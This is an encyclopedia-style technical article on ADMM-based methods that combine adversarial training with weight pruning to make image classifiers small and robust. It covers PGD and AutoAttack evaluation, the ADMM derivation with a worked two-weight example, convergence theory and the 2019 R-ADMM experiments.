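# ADMM-based joint adversarial training and weight pruning

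## Adversarial training, pruning and the ways of combining them

ADMM-based joint adversarial training and weight pruning is a family of methods for making an image classifier both small and hard to fool. The methods train a neural network on deliberately altered images (adversarial training) while forcing most of its weights, the numbers it learns, to zero (pruning). The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is an optimization technique that splits a constrained problem into simpler steps. The constraint here is a limit on the number of nonzero weights. Researchers have proposed such methods since 2019, mainly for phones, vehicles and other devices with little memory, where a wrong classification can do harm. A simpler method is to train a robust network at full size, delete its smallest weights, then train the remaining ones on altered images again. The main question is how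 much accuracy under attack the ADMM methods keep, compared with this simpler method, once most of the weights are gone.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the changes that most increased an image classifier's error and found that barely perceptible ones could cause misclassification. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth alone does not explain it.

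Studies of adversarial attacks have to specify how large a change the attacker may make. Most of the pruning work uses the L-infinity limit, which caps the change to any single pixel value. For a perturbation $\delta$, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|\le\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\epsilon$ is 8/255. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values of an image at once, each by up to eight steps. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack with a particular limit, and it is hard to interpret unless both are stated.

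Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the form of adversarial training on which most later pruning methods build. They wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the data distribution, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximization searches for the permitted change to each image that increases the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even on these changed images.

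Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a realistic network, so the standard approach approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the box of permitted images around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
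4. Pull any value that has left the box back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

One round of PGD is $x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the box around $x$. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. It needs less computation, but when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on its examples at large $\epsilon$, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD.

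After PGD has altered a batch of images, training takes an ordinary gradient step on them. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it isn't obvious that this step lowers the min-max objective. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the exact worst case is a valid descent direction if the loss is smooth. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily. With seven PGD rounds per batch, the CIFAR-10 setting in that paper, each weight update needs about eight forward-backward passes, compared with one in normal training.

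### Why a PGD score flatters the network

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy fell from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

All three figures are upper estimates. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but after a failed attack, a misclassified image may still lie somewhere in the box. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that checking the whole box is computationally intractable in general. A stronger attack gives a lower, more accurate figure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses that an attack that works well on one defence can fail on another. A gap of a point or two between pruning methods under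 PGD might therefore come partly from the attack.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can fail because of its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss vanishes when the network assigns a probability near 1 to the correct class, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing its decisions.

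AutoAttack tests robustness with a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes an error. On one CIFAR-10 model, with perturbations limited to 0.031, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the ensemble.

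That case is extreme, but AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from the published 47.04% to 44.04%. In the one exception, the original paper had used PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation, and AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. PGD can therefore match AutoAttack if given enough restarts. Croce and Hein regard AutoAttack as a minimum test. The public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench* uses it as the standard, but also invites attacks tailored to a particular defence.

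Switching from PGD to AutoAttack seems to affect pruned and dense networks similarly. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, found that the switch lowered measured robust accuracy by roughly the same amount in a dense network and a heavily pruned one, a little under four points. Many pruning papers nevertheless report only PGD results. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine had been evaluated with AutoAttack in their original papers, though a few of the methods are older than the attack.

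### Pruning, masks and sparsity

Trained networks usually have more weights than they need, and pruning removes some of them. The standard procedure comes from *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, by Han, Tran and colleagues (2015). They trained a network normally, removed every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold, and retrained the rest. This method, called magnitude pruning, assumes that a weight close to zero contributes little to the output. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it cut the network AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy.

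Retraining allowed more weights to be pruned before accuracy began to fall. The drop started when about a tenth of the weights remained, compared with about a third without retraining. Han and colleagues also found that retraining worked better when the surviving weights kept their trained values than when they were reinitialized, and that repeated rounds of pruning and retraining could remove more weights without losing accuracy than a single large cut.

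In practice, pruning multiplies the weights element by element by a mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, to give $\theta\odot m$. Fine-tuning then updates only the weights whose mask entry is one. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, so a network with $p$ weights and sparsity $s$ keeps $k=p(1-s)$ of them. At 99% sparsity, a network of 15.3 million weights keeps 153,000.

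Robust pruning methods differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. This preserves accuracy better at a given sparsity, but leaves an irregular pattern of zeros that gives little speedup on ordinary hardware. Filter pruning removes whole convolution filters, the small pattern detectors that make up a layer, leaving a smaller dense network that runs faster without special hardware.

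Pruning methods also differ in how they distribute the cuts across layers. Han and colleagues found that convolutional layers tolerate pruning less well than fully connected ones, and that the first layer tolerates it least, so they gave each layer its own threshold. Several robust pruning methods, including R-ADMM from *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019), instead remove the same share of weights from every layer.

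### The combined problem

Putting the two goals together gives adversarial training with a limit on the number of nonzero weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\theta\|_0\le k$$

The expression $\|\theta\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights. With a uniform budget, each layer has its own $k$. Piras and colleagues instead write the problem as a search for the best mask over a given set of weights, but the difficulty is the same.

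Gradient descent cannot handle the constraint by itself, because the gradient of $\|\theta\|_0$ is zero almost everywhere. Shrinking a weight from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops only when the weight reaches zero. The problem is therefore to choose which $k$ weights to keep. There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100, and real networks have millions of weights. Ranking the weights once is not enough, because the value of keeping one depends on which others remain and on how training readjusts them. Every practical method avoids searching through all the possible choices.

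### Why robustness and sparsity pull apart

Adversarial training requires more network capacity than ordinary training, and pruning reduces that capacity. An ordinary classifier has to place each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, while a robust one has to place the entire box around each image there, which requires a more intricate boundary. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained very small networks with PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify well under normal training.

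Sehwag and colleagues measured how sparsity affects accuracy in VGG4, a small network with four convolutional layers and 0.46 million weights. They trained a separate network from scratch at each level of sparsity, some normally and some adversarially, and compared each with its dense counterpart. At 75% sparsity, which leaves about 115,000 weights, robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell to 0.74 of the dense value, or to 0.79 when both training and attack used the milder limit of 2/255. Clean accuracy fell only to 0.92 of the dense value.

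The 0.92 comes from the normally trained copies, so the experiment compares two kinds of training and doesn't track both accuracies within one robust network. It also uses sparse networks trained from scratch, which may do worse than networks pruned after dense training. Larger networks lost less accuracy, but their robust accuracy still fell faster than their clean accuracy.

A second difficulty is that adversarial training can leave fewer obviously dispensable weights for magnitude pruning to remove. Ye and colleagues plotted the weights of VGG-16, a larger network of the same type, and found fewer of them at zero after adversarial training than after normal training. By contrast, some earlier theoretical work had suggested that moderate sparsity helps robustness, but Ye and colleagues note that this work involved no active defence and that the sparse networks remained vulnerable to attack.

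### Three routes to a small robust network

The most direct approach is to train a small network adversarially from scratch, either a narrow dense one or a sparse one with its mask fixed in advance. Ye and colleagues discuss a study which concluded that, under normal training, this approach matches or beats structured pruning when the target architecture is known. Under adversarial training, however, it runs into the capacity problem from the first step.

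Prune-then-fine-tune begins with the hard part, adversarial training, while the network is still dense. It then fixes a pruning mask in a separate step, usually by weight magnitude, and trains the remaining weights adversarially. *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper from the group behind HYDRA, found that pruned robust networks lost their robustness with ordinary fine-tuning but kept it with adversarial fine-tuning, up to 90% sparsity. The method's weakness is that a magnitude-based mask does not directly account for the adversarial loss, and fine-tuning cannot restore a deleted weight.

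ADMM methods optimize the weights under the sparsity limit before fixing the mask. Adversarial training continues while a penalty pulls the weights towards a sparse copy of themselves, so the network can adjust before any weights are removed. The final mask still removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes. R-ADMM begins with a robust dense network and ends with adversarial fine-tuning, as the simpler pipeline does, so a fair comparison can keep those two stages the same and vary only the pruning stage between them. HYDRA also changes the pruning stage, but it learns an importance score for each weight from the adversarial loss.

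### Datasets and networks

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10. MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, is much easier, and experiments on it usually allow perturbations of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and the pruning studies use a perturbation limit of 8/255 for it. ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training photographs, is used less often because adversarial training on it takes a lot of computation. HYDRA uses a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet.

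LeNet is a small convolutional network from the 1990s. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers. HYDRA's CIFAR-10 version has 15.3 million weights, while the ImageNet original has 138 million. ResNet-18 adds shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. ResNet-50, a deeper version with 25.5 million weights, is used for ImageNet. WideResNet-28-4 has more filters per layer than a standard ResNet and 6.1 million weights, so at 99% sparsity it keeps far fewer weights than VGG-16 does at the same sparsity.

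## How ADMM enforces a sparsity limit during adversarial training

ADMM, which dates from the mid-1970s, alternates between lowering the adversarial loss by gradient descent and enforcing the sparsity limit by sorting the weights. In *Systematic Weight Pruning of DNNs Using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2018) used it to prune networks without adversarial training. Earlier work with ADMM had added a sparsity penalty to the loss, but they fixed in advance how many weights each layer could keep. They cut LeNet-5, trained on MNIST, to a fortieth of its weights without losing accuracy. Han and colleagues' magnitude pruning had cut the same network to a twelfth.

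The longer version, *A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2018), reduced the number of weights in LeNet-5 by a factor of 71 and in AlexNet by a factor of 21, again with no loss of accuracy. R-ADMM is essentially this algorithm with the adversarial loss in place of the ordinary one.

### Two copies of the weights

Write $F(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss in the min-max problem and $\theta_i$ for the weights of layer $i$. Let $S_i$ be the set of all weight settings for that layer with at most $k_i$ nonzero entries. ADMM gives each layer a second copy of its weights, $z_i$, puts the sparsity limit on the copy alone, and requires the two copies to agree:

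$$\min_{\theta,z}\ F(\theta)+\sum_i g_i(z_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i=z_i$$

The function $g_i$ is zero if $z_i$ lies in $S_i$ and infinite otherwise, so it is only the sparsity limit in another notation. This problem has the same solutions as the original one. The split becomes useful once the two copies may disagree for a while, at a price. The augmented Lagrangian sets that price:

$$\mathcal{L}=F(\theta)+\sum_i g_i(z_i)+\sum_i\lambda_i^{\top}(\theta_i-z_i)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|\theta_i-z_i\|_2^2$$

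The multiplier $\lambda_i$ holds one number per weight, which ADMM adjusts as training goes on. The penalty parameter $\rho$ is a positive constant that charges for the squared distance between the copies. Substituting $u_i=\lambda_i/\rho$ and completing the square gives a shorter form:

$$\mathcal{L}=F(\theta)+\sum_i g_i(z_i)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|\theta_i-z_i+u_i\|_2^2-\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|u_i\|_2^2$$

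The variable $u_i$ is the scaled multiplier.

### The three repeated steps

Each round of ADMM updates the trained weights, the sparse copy and the multiplier in turn, holding the other two fixed.

1. **Training.** Reduce the adversarial loss plus a quadratic pull: $\theta^{k+1}\approx\arg\min_\theta\,F(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z^k+u^k\|_2^2$.
2. **Projection.** Replace the sparse copy with the nearest permitted point: $z^{k+1}=\Pi_S(\theta^{k+1}+u^k)$.
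3. **Multiplier update.** Add the remaining disagreement: $u^{k+1}=u^k+\theta^{k+1}-z^{k+1}$.

The training step is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, except that the optimizer adds $\rho(\theta-z+u)$ to the gradient of the loss before updating the weights. This term does not depend on the images, so PGD runs exactly as it would for a dense network with the same weights.

*Progressive Weight Pruning of Deep Neural Networks Using ADMM* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2018) compares the quadratic term with ordinary weight regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero. In ADMM, the quadratic term pulls each weight towards its own target, $z-u$, which changes from round to round.

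The multiplier lets a pruned weight reach zero. Suppose the projection has set an entry of $z$ to zero, but a positive value for the corresponding weight would still give a lower loss. With the quadratic penalty alone, the weight would settle above zero, where the penalty's gradient balances the gradient of the loss. The multiplier adds up the weight's remaining value round by round, which moves the penalty's target below zero until the weight reaches zero.

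The training step takes nearly all the computation, since the projection requires only a sort and the multiplier update only a subtraction. When Zhang and colleagues pruned AlexNet, each round took about a tenth as many iterations as the original training. They reduced the network to 1/15 of its weights in 10 rounds, which therefore took about as much computation as training it once. Reducing it to 1/21 took 40 rounds. R-ADMM runs 30 rounds with $\rho=0.001$. Its pseudocode draws only one batch of images per round, but this is presumably shorthand, because 30 weight updates would barely change a network.

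In principle, the rounds continue until $\theta$ and $z$ nearly agree and $z$ barely changes from one round to the next. Zhang and colleagues test whether the squared distance between $\theta$ and $z$ and the squared distance between successive values of $z$ are both within a small tolerance.

### Projections for single weights, columns and filters

This projection is easy to compute exactly, without searching over masks, even though projecting onto a nonconvex set is usually hard. Setting an entry of $\theta_i+u_i$ to zero adds its square to the squared distance, so the nearest permitted point keeps the $k_i$ entries with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero.

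Ye and colleagues define two more projections for R-ADMM, both of which remove weights in groups. A convolutional layer has $N$ filters, each with $C$ channels of height $H$ and width $W$. For filter pruning, the projection sums the squared entries of $\theta_i+u_i$ in each filter, keeps the filters with the largest sums and sets the others to zero. For column pruning, each group is the weights at one position (the same channel, row and column) across all $N$ filters, and the projection scores the groups in the same way.

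Pruning weights in groups can change which ones survive. For example, if one filter has entries 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has four entries of 0.5, their sums of squares are 0.84 and 1.00. If only one filter can stay, filter pruning keeps the second and discards the 0.9, the largest entry in the layer, which unstructured pruning would have kept. The training step and the multiplier update are identical in all three schemes, so Ye and colleagues could compare them by changing only the projection.

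### A mismatch in R-ADMM's published equations

The 2019 paper mixes the scaled and unscaled conventions for the multiplier $u$. Its Lagrangian and its update, $u\leftarrow u+\rho(\theta-z)$, use the unscaled multiplier, but its training and projection steps use $\theta-z+u$ and $\theta+u$, which are correct only for the scaled one. The three steps given above consistently use the scaled multiplier and match the 2018 derivation by Zhang and colleagues. The unscaled multiplier $\lambda$ works equally well if the update is $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\rho(\theta-z)$ and $\lambda/\rho$ replaces $u$ in the other two steps.

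The two conventions coincide at $\rho=1$. At $\rho=0.001$, the printed update changes the multiplier a thousand times too slowly. After 30 rounds, $u$ could be at most 3% of the largest gap between $\theta$ and $z$, so the projection would rank the weights almost entirely by magnitude. If the experiments used the update as printed, they tested something close to repeated magnitude pruning with a quadratic penalty pulling $\theta$ toward $z$.

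The text makes a similar slip when it describes the projection for single weights as keeping the largest entries of $\theta$. The general formula a page earlier and the descriptions for filters and columns use $\theta+u$.

### The final cut and the retraining

When training stops, the weights to be pruned are close to zero but rarely exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the $k_i$ largest entries of $\theta_i$, permanently set the rest to zero, and retrain the remaining weights once. In the robust version, this retraining is also adversarial.

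How much this cut damages the network depends on how close the removed weights already were to zero. In their 2018 work on progressive pruning, Ye and colleagues found that cutting AlexNet to a thirtieth of its weights in a single ADMM run lowered its top-5 accuracy from 80.3% to 76.7%, even after retraining. (Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's top five predictions.) They then pruned in stages, for example to a fifteenth, then a twenty-fourth, then a thirtieth, holding the weights already removed at zero. The staged run reached 80.2% with the same total training.

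They attribute the leftover weights to the nonconvexity of the training step. Nonconvexity may contribute, but stopping early is enough to cause them, as a convex example with two weights shows.

### A worked example with two weights

Let the network have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and let the loss be

$$F(a,b)=0.5(a-1)^2+2(b-0.8)^2$$

Training without a limit ends at $(1,\,0.8)$ with zero loss. If only one weight may stay, magnitude pruning keeps $a$ because it is larger, and the loss at $(1,0)$ is $2\times0.64=1.28$. Keeping $b$ instead gives a loss of only 0.5 at $(0,\,0.8)$. The loss curves four times as steeply in $b$ as in $a$, which magnitude pruning does not take into account.

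Start ADMM from the trained weights with $z=(1,0)$, the magnitude choice, and $u=(0,0)$. For this loss the training step has an exact solution:

$$a=\frac{1+\rho(z_a-u_a)}{1+\rho},\qquad b=\frac{3.2+\rho(z_b-u_b)}{4+\rho}$$

With $\rho=2$ the rounds go as follows. Each cell gives the value for $a$ and then the value for $b$.

| Round | $\theta$ after training | $\theta+u$ | $z$ after projection | $u$ after update |
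|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.533 | 1, 0.533 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.533 |
| 2 | 1, 0.356 | 1, 0.889 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.889 |
| 3 | 1, 0.237 | 1, 1.126 | 0, 1.126 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | −0.333, 0.909 | 0.667, 0.909 | 0, 0.909 | 0.667, 0 |
| 5 | −0.111, 0.836 | 0.556, 0.836 | 0, 0.836 | 0.556, 0 |
| 6 | −0.037, 0.812 | 0.519, 0.812 | 0, 0.812 | 0.519, 0 |
| Limit | 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0 |

For the first two rounds, the projection keeps the same weight that magnitude pruning would. During these rounds $b$ shrinks slowly, because reducing it raises the loss, and its multiplier $u_b$ grows. In round 3, $b+u_b$ exceeds 1 and the projection keeps $b$ instead. The iterates then converge to $(0,\,0.8)$, the better of the two choices.

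With $\rho=4$ the pull is stronger and $b$ shrinks faster. Its values in the first three rounds are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so $b+u_b$ takes the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and approaches a limit of 0.8. Because $b+u_b$ never reaches 1, ADMM keeps $a$ and ends at a loss of 1.28, the same loss magnitude pruning would have given.

With $\rho=1$, ADMM does not converge. The projection keeps $a$ in odd rounds and $b$ in even rounds, while $\theta$ approaches an alternation between $(0,\,0.914)$ and $(1,\,0.457)$. From round 3 onwards, a hard cut keeps $b$ after an odd round and $a$ after an even round, so the quality of the final network depends on the round in which training stops.

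These three outcomes follow from a condition on where ADMM can come to rest. At rest $\theta=z$, and the training step leaves no net force on any weight, so $\nabla F(\theta)+\rho u=0$. The multiplier of a pruned weight therefore equals minus the gradient of the loss at that weight, divided by $\rho$. A kept weight has zero gradient and so a zero multiplier. For the projection to leave the mask alone, no pruned entry of $\theta+u$ may exceed a kept one:

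$$\max_{j\ \text{pruned}}\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_j}\right|\ \le\ \rho\,\min_{i\ \text{kept}}|\theta_i|$$

If ADMM keeps $a$, the gradient at $b=0$ has size $4\times0.8=3.2$ and the kept weight has size 1, so this choice is stable only if $\rho\ge3.2$. If it keeps $b$, the gradient at $a=0$ has size 1 and the kept weight has size 0.8, so $\rho$ must be at least $1/0.8=1.25$. Neither choice is stable when $\rho$ is below 1.25, and only the better one, keeping $b$, is stable between 1.25 and 3.2. Above 3.2 both are stable, and ADMM stays with whichever it started from.

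### Does ADMM merely inherit the magnitude rule?

The projection and the final cut both keep the largest entries, as magnitude pruning does. The example shows that ADMM can still choose different weights, so any advantage it has need not come only from the extra training. Under conditions that may well occur in practice, however, it chooses nearly the same weights as magnitude pruning would, and any advantage comes mostly from the extra training.

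ADMM's projection step ranks weights by the magnitude of $\theta+u$, where $u$ is the scaled multiplier, so the choice of which weights to keep doesn't depend on size alone. If the loss gradient keeps a small weight from going to zero, its multiplier grows and can bring the weight back into the kept set. In adversarial training, this gradient comes from the adversarial loss, so the choice can also depend on robustness. HYDRA's learned importance scores capture the same information more directly.

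The example extends to any loss that is a sum of two separate quadratics. The ratio of the two thresholds always equals the ratio of the two losses (here, $3.2/1.25 = 1.28/0.5 = 2.56$), so there is always a range of $\rho$ in which ADMM can settle only on the better choice. In real networks, the weights interact and a single $\rho$ applies to millions of them, so nobody can compute the right range beforehand.

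ADMM reproduces the magnitude mask if $\rho$ is too large, as in the run with $\rho=4$, or if training stops too early. With $\rho=2$, the projection has switched to $b$ by the end of round 3, but $\theta$ is still $(1,\,0.237)$, so a hard cut at that point keeps $a$. After one more round, it would keep $b$. If the projection ranks $\theta$ alone, as in R-ADMM's description for single weights, then $b$ in this example shrinks from the start and never recovers, whatever the value of $\rho$. Whether the objection applies to R-ADMM therefore depends partly on details of the code.

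### Choosing the penalty parameter

The thresholds in the example depend on the ratio of gradients to weights, so they can't be used to choose $\rho$ for a real network. The values used in practice vary a good deal. The progressive method for AlexNet used $\rho=0.0015$, doubled for high pruning rates. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic tests in *SAFE*. They pruned ordinary image classifiers with a modified form of ADMM and compared penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

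A large penalty kept the weights close to the sparse copy, so the final pruning did little harm, but the network was less accurate even before pruning. A small penalty produced a good dense network that pruning then damaged. This trade-off became sharper as sparsity rose. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the best penalty was 0.0001 up to 95% sparsity and 0.01 at 99% and above. A comparison that uses the same penalty $\rho$ at every sparsity may therefore understate ADMM's performance at either low or high sparsity.

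Lee and colleagues also tried raising the penalty gradually from zero during training. At 95% sparsity, ResNet-20 reached a clean accuracy of 92.6% with a cosine increase and 90.8% with a constant penalty. At 70% sparsity, the schedule hardly mattered. The constant penalty forced the weights towards a sparse copy almost at once, before the network had learned much. R-ADMM needs a schedule less because it starts from an already robust network, and Ye and colleagues report only a fixed penalty.

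### What the convergence theory covers

ADMM has had convergence proofs for convex problems for decades, but pruning a network is nonconvex in both the loss and the constraint. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Quantization* (Huang, Singhania and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest theorem. It covers quantization, which restricts each weight to a few allowed values, so the set of permitted networks is finite.

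A permitted point $\bar\theta$ is $\rho$-stationary if no permitted point is closer than $\bar\theta$ to $\bar\theta-\rho^{-1}\nabla F(\bar\theta)$. In other words, a gradient step of size $1/\rho$ followed by a projection can lead back to $\bar\theta$. In the two-weight example, this definition reproduces the thresholds of 1.25 and 3.2. Increasing $\rho$ can add $\rho$-stationary points but never removes any, so a smaller $\rho$ gives a more demanding guarantee.

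The theorem needs a large one, however. Let $L$ bound how fast the gradient of $F$ can change, and let $\mu$ measure how far $F$ is from convex, with $\mu=0$ for a convex loss. If

$$\frac{L^2}{\rho}<\frac{\rho-\mu}{2}$$

then every limit point of the algorithm is $\rho$-stationary, and the sparse copy never has a higher loss than the one at the start. In the example $L=4$ and $\mu=0$, so $\rho$ must exceed $\sqrt{32}\approx5.66$. At such values ADMM stays with $a$. The theorem therefore covers the runs in which ADMM gains nothing over magnitude pruning, and it does not cover the run at $\rho=2$ that found the better weight. It is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, but the gap is wide for networks as well. With $\rho=0.001$ the condition would require $L$ below about 0.0007, which means an almost flat loss.

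R-ADMM departs from the theorem in several other ways:

- **The constraint set.** The number of masks is finite, but the kept weights can take any value, so the set of sparse networks is infinite. *SAFE* carries the theorem over to sparsity anyway, and so does a later method, ELSA, whose written proof treats the sparsity set as finite. This gap is probably repairable, since the argument seems to need only that the set contains its own limit points, and the set of sparse networks does.
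- **The order of the steps.** Huang and colleagues project first, then train the weights, then update the multiplier. After an exact training step in that order, the new multiplier equals $-\nabla F(\theta)/\rho$, so it can change only as fast as the gradient does. R-ADMM trains first and projects afterwards, and its multiplier also jumps whenever the mask changes. Wang, Yin and Zeng (2015), in *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, likewise update the smooth part of the problem last, just before the multiplier.
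- **The smoothness of the loss.** Both theorems assume that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, which real networks already violate. Adversarial training adds further jumps, wherever a small change in the weights makes a different perturbation the worst one.
- **The inner attack.** Wang and colleagues can tolerate inexact steps, but only if the errors over all rounds have a finite sum, so the errors have to die away. PGD with a fixed number of steps carries no such promise. Its error may stay the same size from the first round to the last.

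Ye and colleagues claim that R-ADMM is guaranteed to reach a local optimum if $\rho$ suits the problem, but not necessarily a global one. They point out that the quadratic term is strongly convex for any positive $\rho$, but the whole training objective becomes convex only when $\rho$ is large enough to outweigh the nonconvexity of the loss. No theorem so far covers the algorithm as people run it, so support for it has to come from experiments.

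### ADMM pruning without adversaries since 2025

Later work on ordinary networks has changed most parts of the 2018 method. *SAFE* replaces the plain training step with one that searches for flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Each step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, then uses the gradient at that point. This min-max structure resembles adversarial training, but perturbs the weights instead of the images. After the final pruning, the method re-estimates the network's normalization statistics but does no retraining. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, it reached 87.5% clean accuracy, compared with 82.3% for plain ADMM.

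In the same experiments, gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in stages during training, beat plain ADMM on ResNet-20 at every sparsity tested, reaching 85.2% accuracy at 99% sparsity. With VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, ADMM was ahead by about half a point from 90% to 98% sparsity but behind at higher sparsities. So even without adversarial training, ADMM does not guarantee a better network than a careful magnitude pruning schedule.

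Lee and colleagues also attacked these ordinarily trained networks with ten-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. At 90% sparsity, robust accuracy was 56.4% for *SAFE* and 49.8% for plain ADMM. At 98%, both reached 43.3%. Flatness may help a little against weak attacks, but it doesn't replace adversarial training.

An extended version, SAFE+, also changes the projection by multiplying the squared size of each entry by an estimate of how much that weight matters to the loss. In the two-weight example, the natural factors are the curvatures, 1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. The starting scores are then $1\times1^2=1$ and $4\times0.8^2=2.56$, so the projection picks $b$ in the first round without relying on the multiplier. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in ELSA, which prunes large language models. ELSA takes the curvature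 estimates from running averages that the Adam optimizer already stores, so they add almost no overhead.

Most pruning methods for language models work through the network in pieces, trying to reproduce each piece's original output. ELSA instead applies ADMM to the prediction loss of the whole model. The ELSA paper compares this with pruning first and retraining afterwards on the same amount of data, which closely resembles the comparison that matters for robust networks. At 90% sparsity, the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA-2 had a perplexity of 23.1 with ELSA and 34.9 with pruning then retraining, in similar computing time. (Lower perplexity means better text prediction; the dense model scored 7.3.) At 99% sparsity, the perplexities were 40.1 and 71.6.

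ELSA's advantage depends on high sparsity. At 50%, several methods that need less compute did better on the same model, with perplexities around 9 compared with ELSA's 9.8. The weighted projection also helped more at higher sparsity. On a 3-billion-weight model, it lowered perplexity from 29.4 to 28.2 at 70% sparsity and from 65.4 to 48.7 at 90%. R-ADMM uses the unweighted projection and a fixed penalty, so it lacks both refinements that helped most at the sparsities where magnitude is the least reliable guide to which weights to remove.

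## Pruning wide robust networks to narrow ones: the 2019 experiments of Ye and colleagues

Ye and colleagues presented R-ADMM in October 2019 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Most of their experiments compare pruned networks with small networks trained from scratch. The pruned networks perform better, although much of their advantage on MNIST comes from training runs in which the small networks failed to learn. An appendix compares R-ADMM with prune-then-fine-tune on one architecture, ResNet-18, and the results are much closer.

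### Width factors and training settings

In each network, a width factor $w$ multiplies the number of filters in every convolutional layer and the number of units in the hidden fully connected layers. The MNIST network, a LeNet, has $2w$ filters in its first convolutional layer, $4w$ in its second and $64w$ units in its hidden fully connected layer. These come to 32, 64 and 1,024 at $w=16$, and 2, 4 and 64 at $w=1$. For CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues used VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a different LeNet. The first two have their standard widths at $w=16$.

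The main experiments start with a robust network at one width and remove whole filters until it matches a smaller width. A network pruned from $w=8$ to $w=1$ should have the same shape as one trained from scratch at $w=1$, so any difference between the two comes from how they got their weights.

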